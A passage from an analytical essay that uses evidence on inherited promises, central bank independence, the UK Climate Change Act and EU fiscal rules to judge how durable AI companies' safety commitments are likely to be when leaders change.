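| Decider had promised to choose Roll | 73% (227 of 309) | 54% (129 of 238) | 52% (29 of 56) |
| Decider had made no promise | 52% (39 of 75) | 54% (30 of 56) | 56% (19 of 34) |

A promise changed deciders' behavior only when they had made it themselves to the person they faced. Someone else's promise had no visible effect, although deciders understood that it had raised the recipient's expectations. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their own promises in itself, and that the wish to meet expectations cannot explain why promises affect behavior.

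This experiment separates the effect of temptation from that of turnover. When deciders faced the person they had promised, 27 per cent broke their word for 4 euros, whereas 46 per cent left the recipient with nothing when they inherited another person's promise. The payoffs never changed, so new facts played no role.

The evidence that inherited promises have no effect is weaker. Across the two rows, deciders with a new recipient chose Roll in 159 of 294 cases (54 per cent) if that recipient had received a promise, and in 48 of 90 cases (53 per cent) if not. With so few cases in the second group, an effect of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

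Economists still disagree about how to explain promise keeping. Vanberg's students chose whether to promise, so those who did may have been more generous to begin with. That could explain the gap between 73 and 52 per cent in the first column of the table. It cannot easily explain the gap between 73 and 54 per cent in the first row, because everyone in that row had promised and chance determined who got a new recipient. A friendly chat does not seem to be the reason either, since deciders who had made no promise treated their chat partner no better than a stranger. Expectations may still matter in other ways. Within each condition, deciders who thought their recipient was confident were more likely to choose Roll, though Vanberg points out that generous people may assume that others expect generosity.

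A new chief executive resembles a decider with a new recipient, but has much stronger reasons to keep the promise. Vanberg's deciders had no connection to the stranger whose promise they inherited. They had not gained from the promise or agreed to take it over, and nobody could hold the outcome against them later. A chief executive takes over a company whose staff and customers may have come partly because of the promise, and will have to face them if the company breaks it. On the other hand, a pause in AI development could cost billions, and a decision worth 4 euros reveals little about how people behave when that much is at stake. The experiment is most informative about conscience, because it removed nearly every other motive. It suggests that a successor's conscience will do little to make them keep a promise they never made.

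One possible remedy is to have each new director or chief executive make the promise again in their own name. The experiment gives this some support, but promising to choose Roll made students kinder only to the person they had promised. A pledge to named employees or to a regulator might therefore bind a new chief executive more than a pledge to humanity, though Vanberg did not test promises to groups.

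### Forecasts by the people who will have to comply

In 2009, Germany wrote a debt brake into its constitution, requiring its sixteen states to balance their budgets from 2020 onwards, after adjusting for the business cycle. State legislators had about a decade to prepare for this promise, whereas Vanberg's students inherited theirs a few minutes after somebody made it. Heinemann, Janeba and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fiscal Rules and Compliance Expectations* that the politicians who agreed to the debt brake would not necessarily be in power when it took effect.

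A survey went to all 1,861 members of the sixteen state parliaments in 2011 and 2012, and 639 replied. Respondents were asked which states would comply with high probability and what would happen if a state did not. Averaged across the states, 60 per cent of a state's own legislators expected it to comply, compared with 34 per cent of legislators from other states. The gap varied widely between states.

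| State | Legislators in the state who expected it to comply | Legislators elsewhere who expected it to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 89% | 87% |
| Mecklenburg-West Pomerania | 89% | 27% |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 66% | 15% |
| Berlin | 47% | 6% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 18% | 14% |

Legislators might be more hopeful about their own state because they know more about it. Heinemann and colleagues tested this explanation with the states that looked weakest. People with poor information should give answers closer to fifty-fifty, so if outsiders merely knew less, they should have been more hopeful than insiders about a state whose own legislators mostly expected failure. In five such states, including Berlin and North Rhine-Westphalia, insiders were still more hopeful after allowing for other differences. The researchers conclude that insiders are overconfident.

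Members of governing parties were about 6 percentage points more likely to predict that a state would comply, while members of budget committees, who presumably knew the figures best, were about 4 points less likely. Legislators who expected a state to get away with breaking the rule, for example through extra transfers or a relaxed constitution, were less confident that it would comply.

Heinemann, Janeba and Todtenhaupt (2021), in *Incumbency and Expectations of Fiscal Rule Compliance*, tested whether governing-party legislators are more hopeful about compliance simply because optimists are more likely to join governing parties. They used a second survey of the parliaments, taken between late 2014 and early 2016, after several governments had changed. The two rounds produced 1,302 responses. This time they compared answers on a scale from −4 (compliance is impossible) to +4 (certain). Among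 legislators who were in government during the first round, the change in score was 2.9 points lower for those who then lost power than for those who kept it. Among those in opposition, the change was 2.4 points higher for those who gained power than for those who did not. The same people therefore changed their forecasts when they moved into or out of government, though only 116 respondents had done so.

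The gap between governing and opposition parties also widened as 2020 approached. The average answer rose from 1.38 to 2.14 in governing parties and fell from 0.51 to −0.32 in the opposition, even though state finances had improved a great deal. No state had a surplus in 2010, but nine did in 2014. More than three quarters of legislators considered the debt brake desirable, so dislike of the rule probably explains little of the opposition's pessimism.

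Heinemann and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which politicians overrate their chances of winning elections and voters divide the credit for compliance between the current government and the previous one. A newly elected government bears the full burden of its budget cuts but gets only part of the credit, so it makes less effort to comply than a re-elected one would. Suppose the state has an 80 per cent chance of complying if the government stays in office and 50 per cent if the opposition takes over, and each side thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The government then puts the probability of compliance at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68 per cent. The opposition puts it at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 62 per cent.

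The survey did not test whether voters divide the credit like this. If outsiders divide credit this way at companies, a new chief executive who carries out a painful pause will share the praise with the founder who promised it. That would give successors another reason to let a promise lapse, even if they have nothing against it.

Heinemann and colleagues could also use the second round to study how legislators react to bad news. Almost a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, and state governments expected their spending to rise sharply. Some parliaments received the survey before arrivals peaked and others after. Opposition legislators surveyed afterwards were about 2.2 points more pessimistic than those surveyed before. Legislators in governing parties were only slightly more pessimistic, and that change could be due to chance. The difference between the two reactions is only marginally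 significant, but it fits the rest of the survey. People in charge may be slow to admit that a promise has become harder to keep.

These results concern what legislators expected, which may differ from what their states later did. About two thirds of the legislators did not reply, and those who did gave their names, so some may have followed the party line despite a guarantee of confidentiality. Unlike a parliament, a company board usually has no organised opposition with a reason to predict failure. The survey still casts doubt on a common kind of evidence, company leaders' statements that they are confident of meeting their own safety commitments. Even sincere leaders are likely to be too confident. Outsiders and former directors would be a useful check, although they may have their own motives for pessimism.

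### Alliances after a change of leader

Military alliances provide a record of how successors treated inherited promises when the stakes were high. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* estimates that states fulfil about 75 per cent of their alliance commitments. In its data, which run from 1816 to 1944, states were much more likely to break a commitment if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed. A shift in power may have made the alliance a bad bargain, so the change in policymaking is the closer parallel to leadership turnover.

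Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied leadership turnover using alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They identified the cases in which the new leader depended on different groups in society from the old one. These changes were associated with ending alliances before their scheduled date in nondemocratic states, but not in democracies.

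Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found the same pattern in economic sanctions and United Nations votes. They argue that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course. Trade policy was an exception, becoming more likely to change in both democracies and autocracies when a leader with different supporters took office. This exception may depend on what is measured, since Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader made World Trade Organization disputes much more likely in autocracies but no more likely in democracies.

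Democratic institutions probably don't explain all of this stability. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders design their alliances carefully because breaking them is damaging. If so, democracies may keep more promises partly because they make promises that are easier to keep. Similarly, an AI company might have a perfect record only because it promised very little. In nondemocracies, a new ruling group may come to power through a coup or revolution, and the same upheaval can change which allies the country needs. Some of the broken alliances may therefore have ended because the country's needs had changed.

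In a company, the nearest equivalent of a leader's supporters is the shareholders and others whose votes can keep a chief executive in office. If the alliance findings carry over, an ordinary change of chief executive under the same owners should do fairly little damage to a safety commitment, but a takeover or stock market listing that shifts voting power could do much more. Companies also have few of the obstacles that slow a new democratic leader. Anthropic's board, for instance, had the power to amend the 2023 policy. In this respect, many companies probably resemble the nondemocratic states.

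The comparison has limits, because an alliance is a promise to another government, which will notice if its ally leaves and may be able to retaliate. A safety framework usually has no such partner. It is also easier to tell that an alliance has ended early than that a safety framework has been weakened, because the treaty has a scheduled end date.

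## What handing decisions to independent bodies has achieved: central banks and climate advisers

A government has no foreign ally to enforce the promises it makes to its own citizens, but it can create a domestic body whose job is to keep them. Governments have done this most often with interest rates, and economists have records going back to 1950 of how central banks fared under later politicians. The record for climate policy is shorter, the target is decades away, and the independent body can only advise.

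### How to score independence

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the charters of central banks in 72 countries, as they stood between 1950 and 1989. It rates each charter on 16 legal questions, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), and combines the ratings into a single index.

| Part of the law | Weight | Examples that score 1 | Examples that score 0 |
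|---|---|---|---|
| The governor's appointment, term and dismissal | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years; no provision for dismissal | A term of under four years; the executive may dismiss at will |
| Control of monetary policy | 0.15 | The bank has the final word on its legal objectives | The executive always has priority |
| Mandate | 0.15 | Price stability comes first, and the bank prevails if goals conflict | The stated goals leave out price stability |
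| Limits on lending to government | 0.50 | The bank may not lend directly to the government | The law sets no limits |

Lending counts for half the score because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, which causes inflation. The grades run from 0 to 1 in fairly small steps. For example, a charter scores 0.83 on dismissal if the government may remove the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy.

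In the 1980s, the scores ranged from 0.10 in Poland to 0.69 in West Germany. The median was almost the same in rich countries (0.33) as in developing ones (0.34), although inflation was far higher in many developing countries.

Governments do not always follow a central bank's charter. Argentine law gave the bank's governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. They reasoned that replacing governors more often than every four or five years seriously weakens independence, because governors then serve shorter terms than most elected governments.

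The table compares five countries. The inflation rates are converted from the logarithms in the original.

| Country | Legal index, 1980s | Changes of governor per year, 1950–89 | Average yearly inflation, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 0.93 | 318% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3% |

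On paper, Turkey's central bank was nearly as well protected as the American one, but Turkey replaced its governor three times as often. Counting replacements is also an imperfect measure of independence, because an obedient governor may stay for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of the rich countries in the study.

### The link with inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries, using average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Yet Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment. This was surprisingly favorable to independence, since Rogoff's model implies that a strict central banker will do less to protect jobs in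 a crisis. With only 16 countries, though, a few cases such as West Germany and Switzerland strongly influence the results.

Cukierman and colleagues found the same link with inflation in rich countries, using 79 observations, each covering one country in one decade. Their estimate implies that moving from Norway's legal score (0.17) to West Germany's is associated with inflation about 3 percentage points lower. The limits on lending accounted for this result, while the rules on governors, mandates and policy disputes added nothing significant. This suggests that a narrow restriction people can check works better than a well-worded mission.

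In developing countries, inflation had no visible relation to the legal index but was strongly related to how often governors changed. For a country with 10 per cent inflation, one additional change of governor every two years was associated with inflation of about 30 per cent instead. Part of this relationship arises because governors also lose their jobs when inflation is high. Comparing successive decades, Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation later, and vice versa.

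A safety framework, like a central bank's charter, may not show how independent a body is in practice. An outsider who wants to know whether an AI company's safety team is independent should read the framework and also count how often the company has replaced the team's head.

Later researchers had many more reforms to study. Romelli coded the central bank laws of 154 countries and, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, describes five decades of change, generally towards more independence. Garriga (2016) covered 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. In 2020, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez used this kind of data for 118 developing countries and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, and that the link was stronger in democracies. They attribute earlier studies' failure to find a link to small samples and old data.

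### Posen's objection

In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen argued that these studies had mistaken a symptom for a cause. Banks and other lenders dislike inflation because borrowers repay them in money that buys less. Where lenders are politically strong, they get both low inflation and an independent central bank. The bank's legal independence would then explain very little of the low inflation, because the lenders would have secured it anyway.

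Posen built an index of the financial sector's power to oppose inflation, using features such as the structure of the banking industry and whether the country was federal. The index predicted both central bank independence and low inflation, and once he controlled for it, legal independence explained little more about inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that measures of independence may capture only the proximate cause of low inflation.

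If Posen is right, a company cannot protect a safety promise just by creating a committee to guard it. The committee will last only while someone powerful supports it, and that support may be enough to protect the promise without a committee.

Economists have tried to answer him by comparing each country with itself before and after a reform, which removes the influence of anything that stays fixed, such as a federal constitution. This comparison can still mislead if a change in public opinion led to both the reform and lower inflation. New Zealand, for instance, had already brought inflation down from about 18 per cent in 1987 to single figures when its central bank law took effect in 1990.

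*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that reform should help most where politicians face moderate checks. Where checks are strong, policy is not very bad to begin with, and where there are almost none, politicians will ignore the reform. The data on central bank reforms fitted this pattern. The paper also found signs that governments which lost control of the money supply made up for it elsewhere, for example by spending more. An AI company might respond similarly to a body that controlled only public releases, by using a dangerous model internally.

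In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled the results of 59 studies. They found that journals had been more likely to publish results showing a benefit from independence, but that an effect on inflation remained after they corrected for this. So independence probably lowers inflation, but by less than the early charts suggested, and mostly in countries where something else already restrains the government.

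### Turkey after 2019

Turkey gave its central bank much stronger legal independence in 2001, after a financial crisis, and made price stability the bank's main goal. When the country moved to a presidential system in 2018, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to appoint the governor alone. He held the unusual view that high interest rates cause inflation.

In July 2019 Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, and said publicly that Çetinkaya had failed to cut rates when told to. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the main rate from 24 to 8.25 per cent in ten months. In November 2020, as the lira was falling, Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister. Ağbal raised the rate to 19 per cent, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened.

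Erdoğan removed three more members of the rate-setting committee that October. By early 2023 the main rate was down to 8.5 per cent. Official inflation rose from 16 per cent in March 2021 to more than 85 per cent in October 2022. The war in Ukraine was pushing up energy prices across Europe, but euro-area inflation that month was below 11 per cent.

After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan changed course, and two new governors raised the interest rate to 50 per cent. Inflation was still around 31 per cent at the end of 2025. Turkey changed its central bank governor five times in the six years from 2019 to 2024, or 0.83 times a year, about double its average for 1950 to 1989.

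Erdoğan kept replacing the central bank's governors until one agreed with him, so he did not need to repeal its mandate, which still put price stability first. New facts can hardly explain the rate cuts of 2021, since few economists with nothing to gain would have lowered rates while inflation was rising. Choosing between the other two causes is harder. Erdoğan was a successor to the government that made the promise, but his own governments had tolerated an independent bank for more than a decade before he attacked it.

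### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The US Federal Reserve is harder to take over. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms and vote on interest rates alongside the heads of regional banks, so the chair has one of twelve votes when every seat is filled. The Senate must confirm each governor, and the president may remove one only "for cause".

President Trump appointed Jerome Powell, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2018. Trump later attacked Powell relentlessly for not doing more to lower borrowing costs, and the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the central bank, according to OPB's *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as next chair of the Federal Reserve* (2026). In March 2026, a federal judge threw out the subpoenas. The judge found abundant evidence that their main purpose was to make Powell give in or resign, according to lexingtonky.news' *US Senate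 approves Warsh, Trump’s pick to replace Powell as Fed chair*.

Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, blocked a committee vote on Powell's successor until prosecutors agreed to drop the case. The Senate confirmed Kevin Warsh in May by 54 votes to 45, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed chair*. Powell broke with tradition and stayed on as an ordinary governor, which left Trump one fewer seat to fill.

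Trump had meanwhile tried to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038. In August 2025 he announced her removal over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Cook could stay in office while her case continued. It did so on the narrow ground that the president had not given her notice and a chance to respond. But the majority also held that courts may review a dismissal and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext, and governors would have this in mind when they voted.

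The justices did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was sufficient cause to remove her, so Trump tried again. In August 2026, the White House gave her 21 days to answer the allegation, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. Trump then set up a three-member committee of inquiry that includes Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has declined to appear and that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The administration has set the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

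So far, the new chair has not delivered the lower rates that Trump wanted. In October 2026 the rate-setting committee held its main rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, and Cook was one of two members who voted to raise it (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). Officials had signalled that they might raise rates again by the end of the year (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). Inflation was well above the 2 per cent target, and some analysts wondered why the committee had not raised rates already. Political pressure may have contributed, but nobody outside the committee can tell.

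The Fed's long, staggered terms gave other people time to react, and several had to. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026) quotes the journalist Nick Timiraos, who called the checks on Trump piecemeal until the Democrats won the Senate in November. If one more justice had sided with Trump, he could have removed Cook while she was fighting her case.

Other American agencies have lost this protection. On the day of the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court also decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the exception relies on the precedent of the national banks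 that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, and suggests that courts may look for similar predecessors when they judge other agencies. A federal AI safety regulator would have no predecessor from that period. Congress could still create such a regulator, but a new president could probably dismiss its head on the first day in office.

### The UK Climate Change Act

The British government made a much longer promise in the Climate Change Act 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to 3. The Act required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 80 per cent below the 1990 level by 2050. In 2019, Parliament raised the target to 100 per cent, or net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as the country still emits.

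A minister in 2008 could safely ignore a target for 2050, so the Act divides the period into five-year carbon budgets, each a cap on total emissions. The government has to set each budget about twelve years before it begins. Ministers therefore mostly set limits for their successors and have to meet the limits their predecessors set. The budgets also let the public check progress decades before 2050.

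| Carbon budget | Cap (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | Met, 1% below the cap |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | Met, 14% below |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | Met, 15% below |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | Still running |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | |
| 2033–2037 | 965 | |

The Act also lets a government change a budget it has already set, but only if the circumstances behind the original decision have changed significantly, and only after asking for expert advice. The government may borrow up to 1 per cent of the next budget and may carry a surplus forward.

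The advice comes from the Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts. It recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply. Like the fiscal councils that comment on public finances, it cannot make policy. Ministers can choose a different budget from the one it recommends as long as they publish their reasons, but they accepted the recommended level for all six budgets in the table.

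By 2024, UK emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level, and governments led by both main parties had kept the Climate Change Act. Some of this success was luck, because the financial crisis reduced emissions during the first carbon budget and the pandemic did so during the third. Much of the remaining reduction came from replacing coal in power stations, which most households hardly noticed. The later budgets require changes to home heating and cars, and the Climate Change Committee has warned repeatedly that the government's plans fall short of them.

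Courts can enforce the Act to some extent. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its budgets unlawful. Each time, ministers had to write a better plan, but the judges did not order any particular cut in emissions.

Posen's objection applies here too. The Parliament that voted 463 to 3 for the Act probably wanted to cut emissions anyway, so it is hard to say how much the Act added. The Act is being tested now that this agreement has ended. In October 2025, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election, which is due by 2029. Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives, also wants to abandon net zero. Any government with an ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal the Act, and neither the Committee nor the courts could stop it.

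AI companies' promises have a similar shape, with the costly pause coming last, so a good early record proves little there too.

### What AI safety has and lacks

AI safety has no single measure comparable to the inflation rate, and tests for dangerous capabilities can be inconclusive. Some promises are much easier to check, such as publishing test results before a release or keeping enough money in reserve to survive a pause. The finding about lending limits suggests putting an independent body in charge of these promises first, and leaving broader questions about acceptable risk until risk can be measured better.

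AI safety also has few independent bodies that can make binding decisions. A central bank sets the interest rate itself, and a government that disagrees has to attack the bank in public. METR and other outside evaluators can publish a worrying result, but they cannot stop a release, so a company that disagrees can go ahead with it. They are in a weaker position than the Climate Change Committee, whose advice ministers must at least answer. A company's board can stop a release. At Anthropic, an outside trust has a say in who sits on the board, which is closer to choosing the governors of a central bank than to advising them.

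The hardest thing to copy is probably the constituency that punishes broken promises. Lenders know that inflation loses them money, and they can sell a currency within hours, as they did when Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal. A dangerous AI model could harm almost anyone, but most people own nothing they could sell in protest, and they may not learn of a broken promise until much later. Investors can react at once, but a long pause would cost them money. The nearest equivalent to the lenders may be the researchers who build the models. They see the test results, companies compete to hire them, and some joined because of the safety promises. But many also own shares in the company, so a pause would cost them money too.

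## Fiscal rules: how often they are broken and which ones hold

A safety framework resembles a fiscal rule more than a central bank. Both the framework and the rule set a limit in advance and oblige whoever is in charge to respond when somebody crosses it. In 2021, 105 countries had at least one fiscal rule, up from 23 in 1995, according to *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability?* (López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou, 2024). European governments have broken theirs about half the time.

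### The European record

The members of the European Union agreed the Stability and Growth Pact in 1997, shortly before most of them adopted the euro. They feared that heavy borrowing by one country would cause trouble for the others and for their shared central bank. The European Fiscal Board advises the European Commission on budget policy, and its staff keep a database of whether each country's figures stay inside the pact's limits. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* now covers the years 1998 to 2025 and four rules, which until 2024 worked roughly as follows:

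- **Deficit rule:** the government's deficit may not exceed 3 per cent of GDP, the value of a year's output. The tracker tolerates an excess of up to half a point for one year.
- **Debt rule:** public debt must be below 60 per cent of GDP, or the excess must shrink by an average of one twentieth a year.
- **Structural balance rule:** the budget balance, after removing the effects of the business cycle and one-off items, must meet a target set for each country or improve by at least 0.5 per cent of GDP a year.
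- **Expenditure rule:** spending may grow no faster than the economy's estimated long-run potential, and more slowly if the country still has a deficit to cut.

The tracker measures numerical compliance, which depends only on the figures. The Commission and the Council, where national ministers vote, decide legal compliance and may take many exceptions into account. The two kinds of compliance can differ a great deal. Larch, Busse and Jankovics (2021), in *Enforcement of Fiscal Rules*, looked at the 22 countries that had accepted a stricter budget treaty in 2012. The EU had opened proceedings for a significant deviation against only one of them, Romania, although the figures of several larger countries also pointed to clear problems.

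The table shows the share of cases in which the 28 countries then in the EU complied with the EU's fiscal rules, based on *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020).

| Rule | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Expenditure | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
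| All four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

With data through 2021, the average was still slightly above half. Some of the early scores are hypothetical, because the database applies all four rules to every year, including the years before the expenditure rule began in 2011.

Sweden, Denmark, Estonia and Finland were among the countries that complied in at least two thirds of cases, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied in a third or less. Average compliance was 42 per cent in countries with debts above 90 per cent of GDP and 70 per cent in those with debts below 60 per cent. Part of that gap arises because a country with low debt passes the debt rule every year without doing anything.

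Compliance with the deficit and debt rules also rises and falls with the economy. In a boom, tax revenue grows and the deficit shrinks even if the government makes no effort. More than 80 per cent of EU countries met both rules in 2007, just before the financial crisis, but far fewer met the two rules that try to exclude the effects of the boom. Larch and Santacroce call this a false sense of safety. Similarly, an AI company may pass its capability tests only because its models are still too weak to fail them.

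From 2011, EU assessors treated a country as broadly compliant with the structural and expenditure rules if it missed them by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. The database shows that in the following years, the average shortfall of the countries that missed moved towards 0.5 per cent. Larch and Santacroce call this a magnet effect and conclude that governments systematically used up the margin of tolerance.

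Since 2025, the definitions have been easier for the most indebted countries to meet. A country with debt of 140 per cent of GDP once had to cut it by about 4 percentage points a year, one twentieth of the excess over 60 per cent, but now has to cut it by only 1 point a year. Compliance could therefore improve even if governments do nothing differently. In 2025, eleven of the 27 EU members still had deficits above 3 per cent of GDP and twelve had debts above 60 per cent, according to Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026).

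### Five ways around a limit

A government that wants to spend more than its rule allows rarely announces that it is breaking the rule. It has several gentler methods.

A government that breaks a fiscal rule can persuade the enforcers to do nothing. In November 2003, the European Commission proposed the next step in disciplinary proceedings against France and Germany, whose deficits had been above the Stability and Growth Pact's limit of 3 per cent of GDP since the year before. The other countries' finance ministers had to approve this step, and enough of them refused to block it. Two years later, governments rewrote the pact to take more account of the business cycle. Germany had demanded the pact under an earlier chancellor, so in its case a successor broke the promise. But Jacques Chirac was president of France both when the pact was agreed and when France breached it, which suggests that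 France broke the rule because of temptation rather than a change of leader.

Ministers who vote on whether to punish another country know that their own may be next. The pact also has little legal backing, because the EU treaty excludes the usual route to the courts for its deficit limits, as Dermine and Larch (2023) explain in *Solving the Enforcement Dilemma of the EU Fiscal Rules*. The pact allows fines, but Larch and colleagues point out that they are time-inconsistent, because countries usually qualify for a fine when their economies are already in trouble, and by then nobody wants to impose one. In 2016, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, but set both fines at zero.

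Another method is to move the target. In 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a falling limit on the federal deficit that was due to reach zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by more than $10 billion, automatic cuts would apply to a wide range of programmes. Supporters hoped these cuts would be unpleasant enough that politicians would agree on better ones first. In 1987, when the next year's limit was clearly out of reach, Congress raised it and postponed a balanced budget until 1993.

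| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit exceeded the 1985 Act's limit every year, even after Congress raised the limits in 1987. Ronald Reagan signed both laws, so a change of president cannot explain that first loosening. The automatic cuts depended only on the forecast at the start of the year, so later overruns did not trigger them. By 1990, the cuts would have been enormous, partly because the government was paying to rescue failed savings banks, and Congress replaced the deficit targets with caps on annual spending and a requirement to offset new tax cuts. The new rules applied to decisions that Congress controlled, while the deficit also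 depended on the economy. They worked better for most of the 1990s, helped by a long boom.

Governments can also appear to comply with a fiscal rule by publishing optimistic forecasts. In 2013, Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that official budget forecasts in the euro area became too optimistic when a country was in danger of breaching the 3 per cent deficit limit. The bias was smaller in countries with strong national rules and independent forecasters. Greece is the extreme case. In spring 2009, its government reported a planned deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP for that year. After an election in October, a new government raised the estimate to about 12.5 per cent, and the final figure was above 15. False statistics contributed to the gap, as did optimistic forecasts. The true numbers came out only after the government changed, so turnover can help expose a broken promise.

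Escape clauses let governments legally depart from fiscal rules, but governments can be slow to deactivate them. The EU activated the pact's general escape clause in March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the economy. A year later, the Commission said that the main test for deactivating it would be whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output reached that level in the second half of 2021, but the clause stayed active until the end of 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rise in energy prices had created new reasons to keep it.

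A narrower clause has since begun to expand in the same way. In 2025, the EU let countries exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP to pay for defence. The European Commission then offered to let them use part of that allowance to reduce their dependence on imported fossil fuels (*2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience*, 2026). The chair of the European Fiscal Board, Pieter Hasekamp, had accepted the defence exception as a clear emergency but found the geopolitical case for the energy exception less obvious, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*.

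The fifth method is to amend the rule or move spending outside it, and Germany has done both. Christian Democrats and Social Democrats together adopted the debt brake in 2009, and it bound both the federal government and the states. It limited the federal structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP, with a transition from 2011 to 2016. The federal government kept to its limit through the 2010s, when growth and falling interest rates made that fairly easy. The states' limit took effect in the first year of the pandemic, and most states immediately declared an emergency. The forecasts that state legislators had made in the earlier survey were therefore never tested in a normal year.

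Germany's parliament suspended the debt brake, its limit on federal borrowing, every year from 2020 to 2023. In 2022 it also amended the constitution to create a €100 billion fund for the armed forces outside the limit. The government tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing authority into a climate fund, but the Constitutional Court ruled the transfer void in November 2023. A year later, the governing coalition collapsed in an argument over the debt brake.

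Friedrich Merz, the leader of the Christian Democrats, campaigned in the next election on keeping the debt brake. In March 2025, a few weeks after winning, he joined the Social Democrats and Greens in loosening it. They exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP, set up a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate, and allowed the states small deficits. They passed the change in the outgoing parliament because they would not have had the required two-thirds majority in the new one. The European Commission (2026) noted that Germany's total deficit was below the EU's 3 per cent limit in 2025 but would exceed it in 2026 under the government's plans.

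Whether the debt brake failed is debatable. The threat from Russia and doubts about American protection were new, and some of those who had favoured the rule in 2009 now thought it mistaken. Merz's quick reversal after the election looks more like giving in to temptation. In either case, the same two party families adopted the limit and later loosened it. The two-thirds requirement worked much like the cost of overruling in Lohmann's model. It made the change slow, public and damaging to the politicians involved, but did not prevent it.

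### Which rules governments keep

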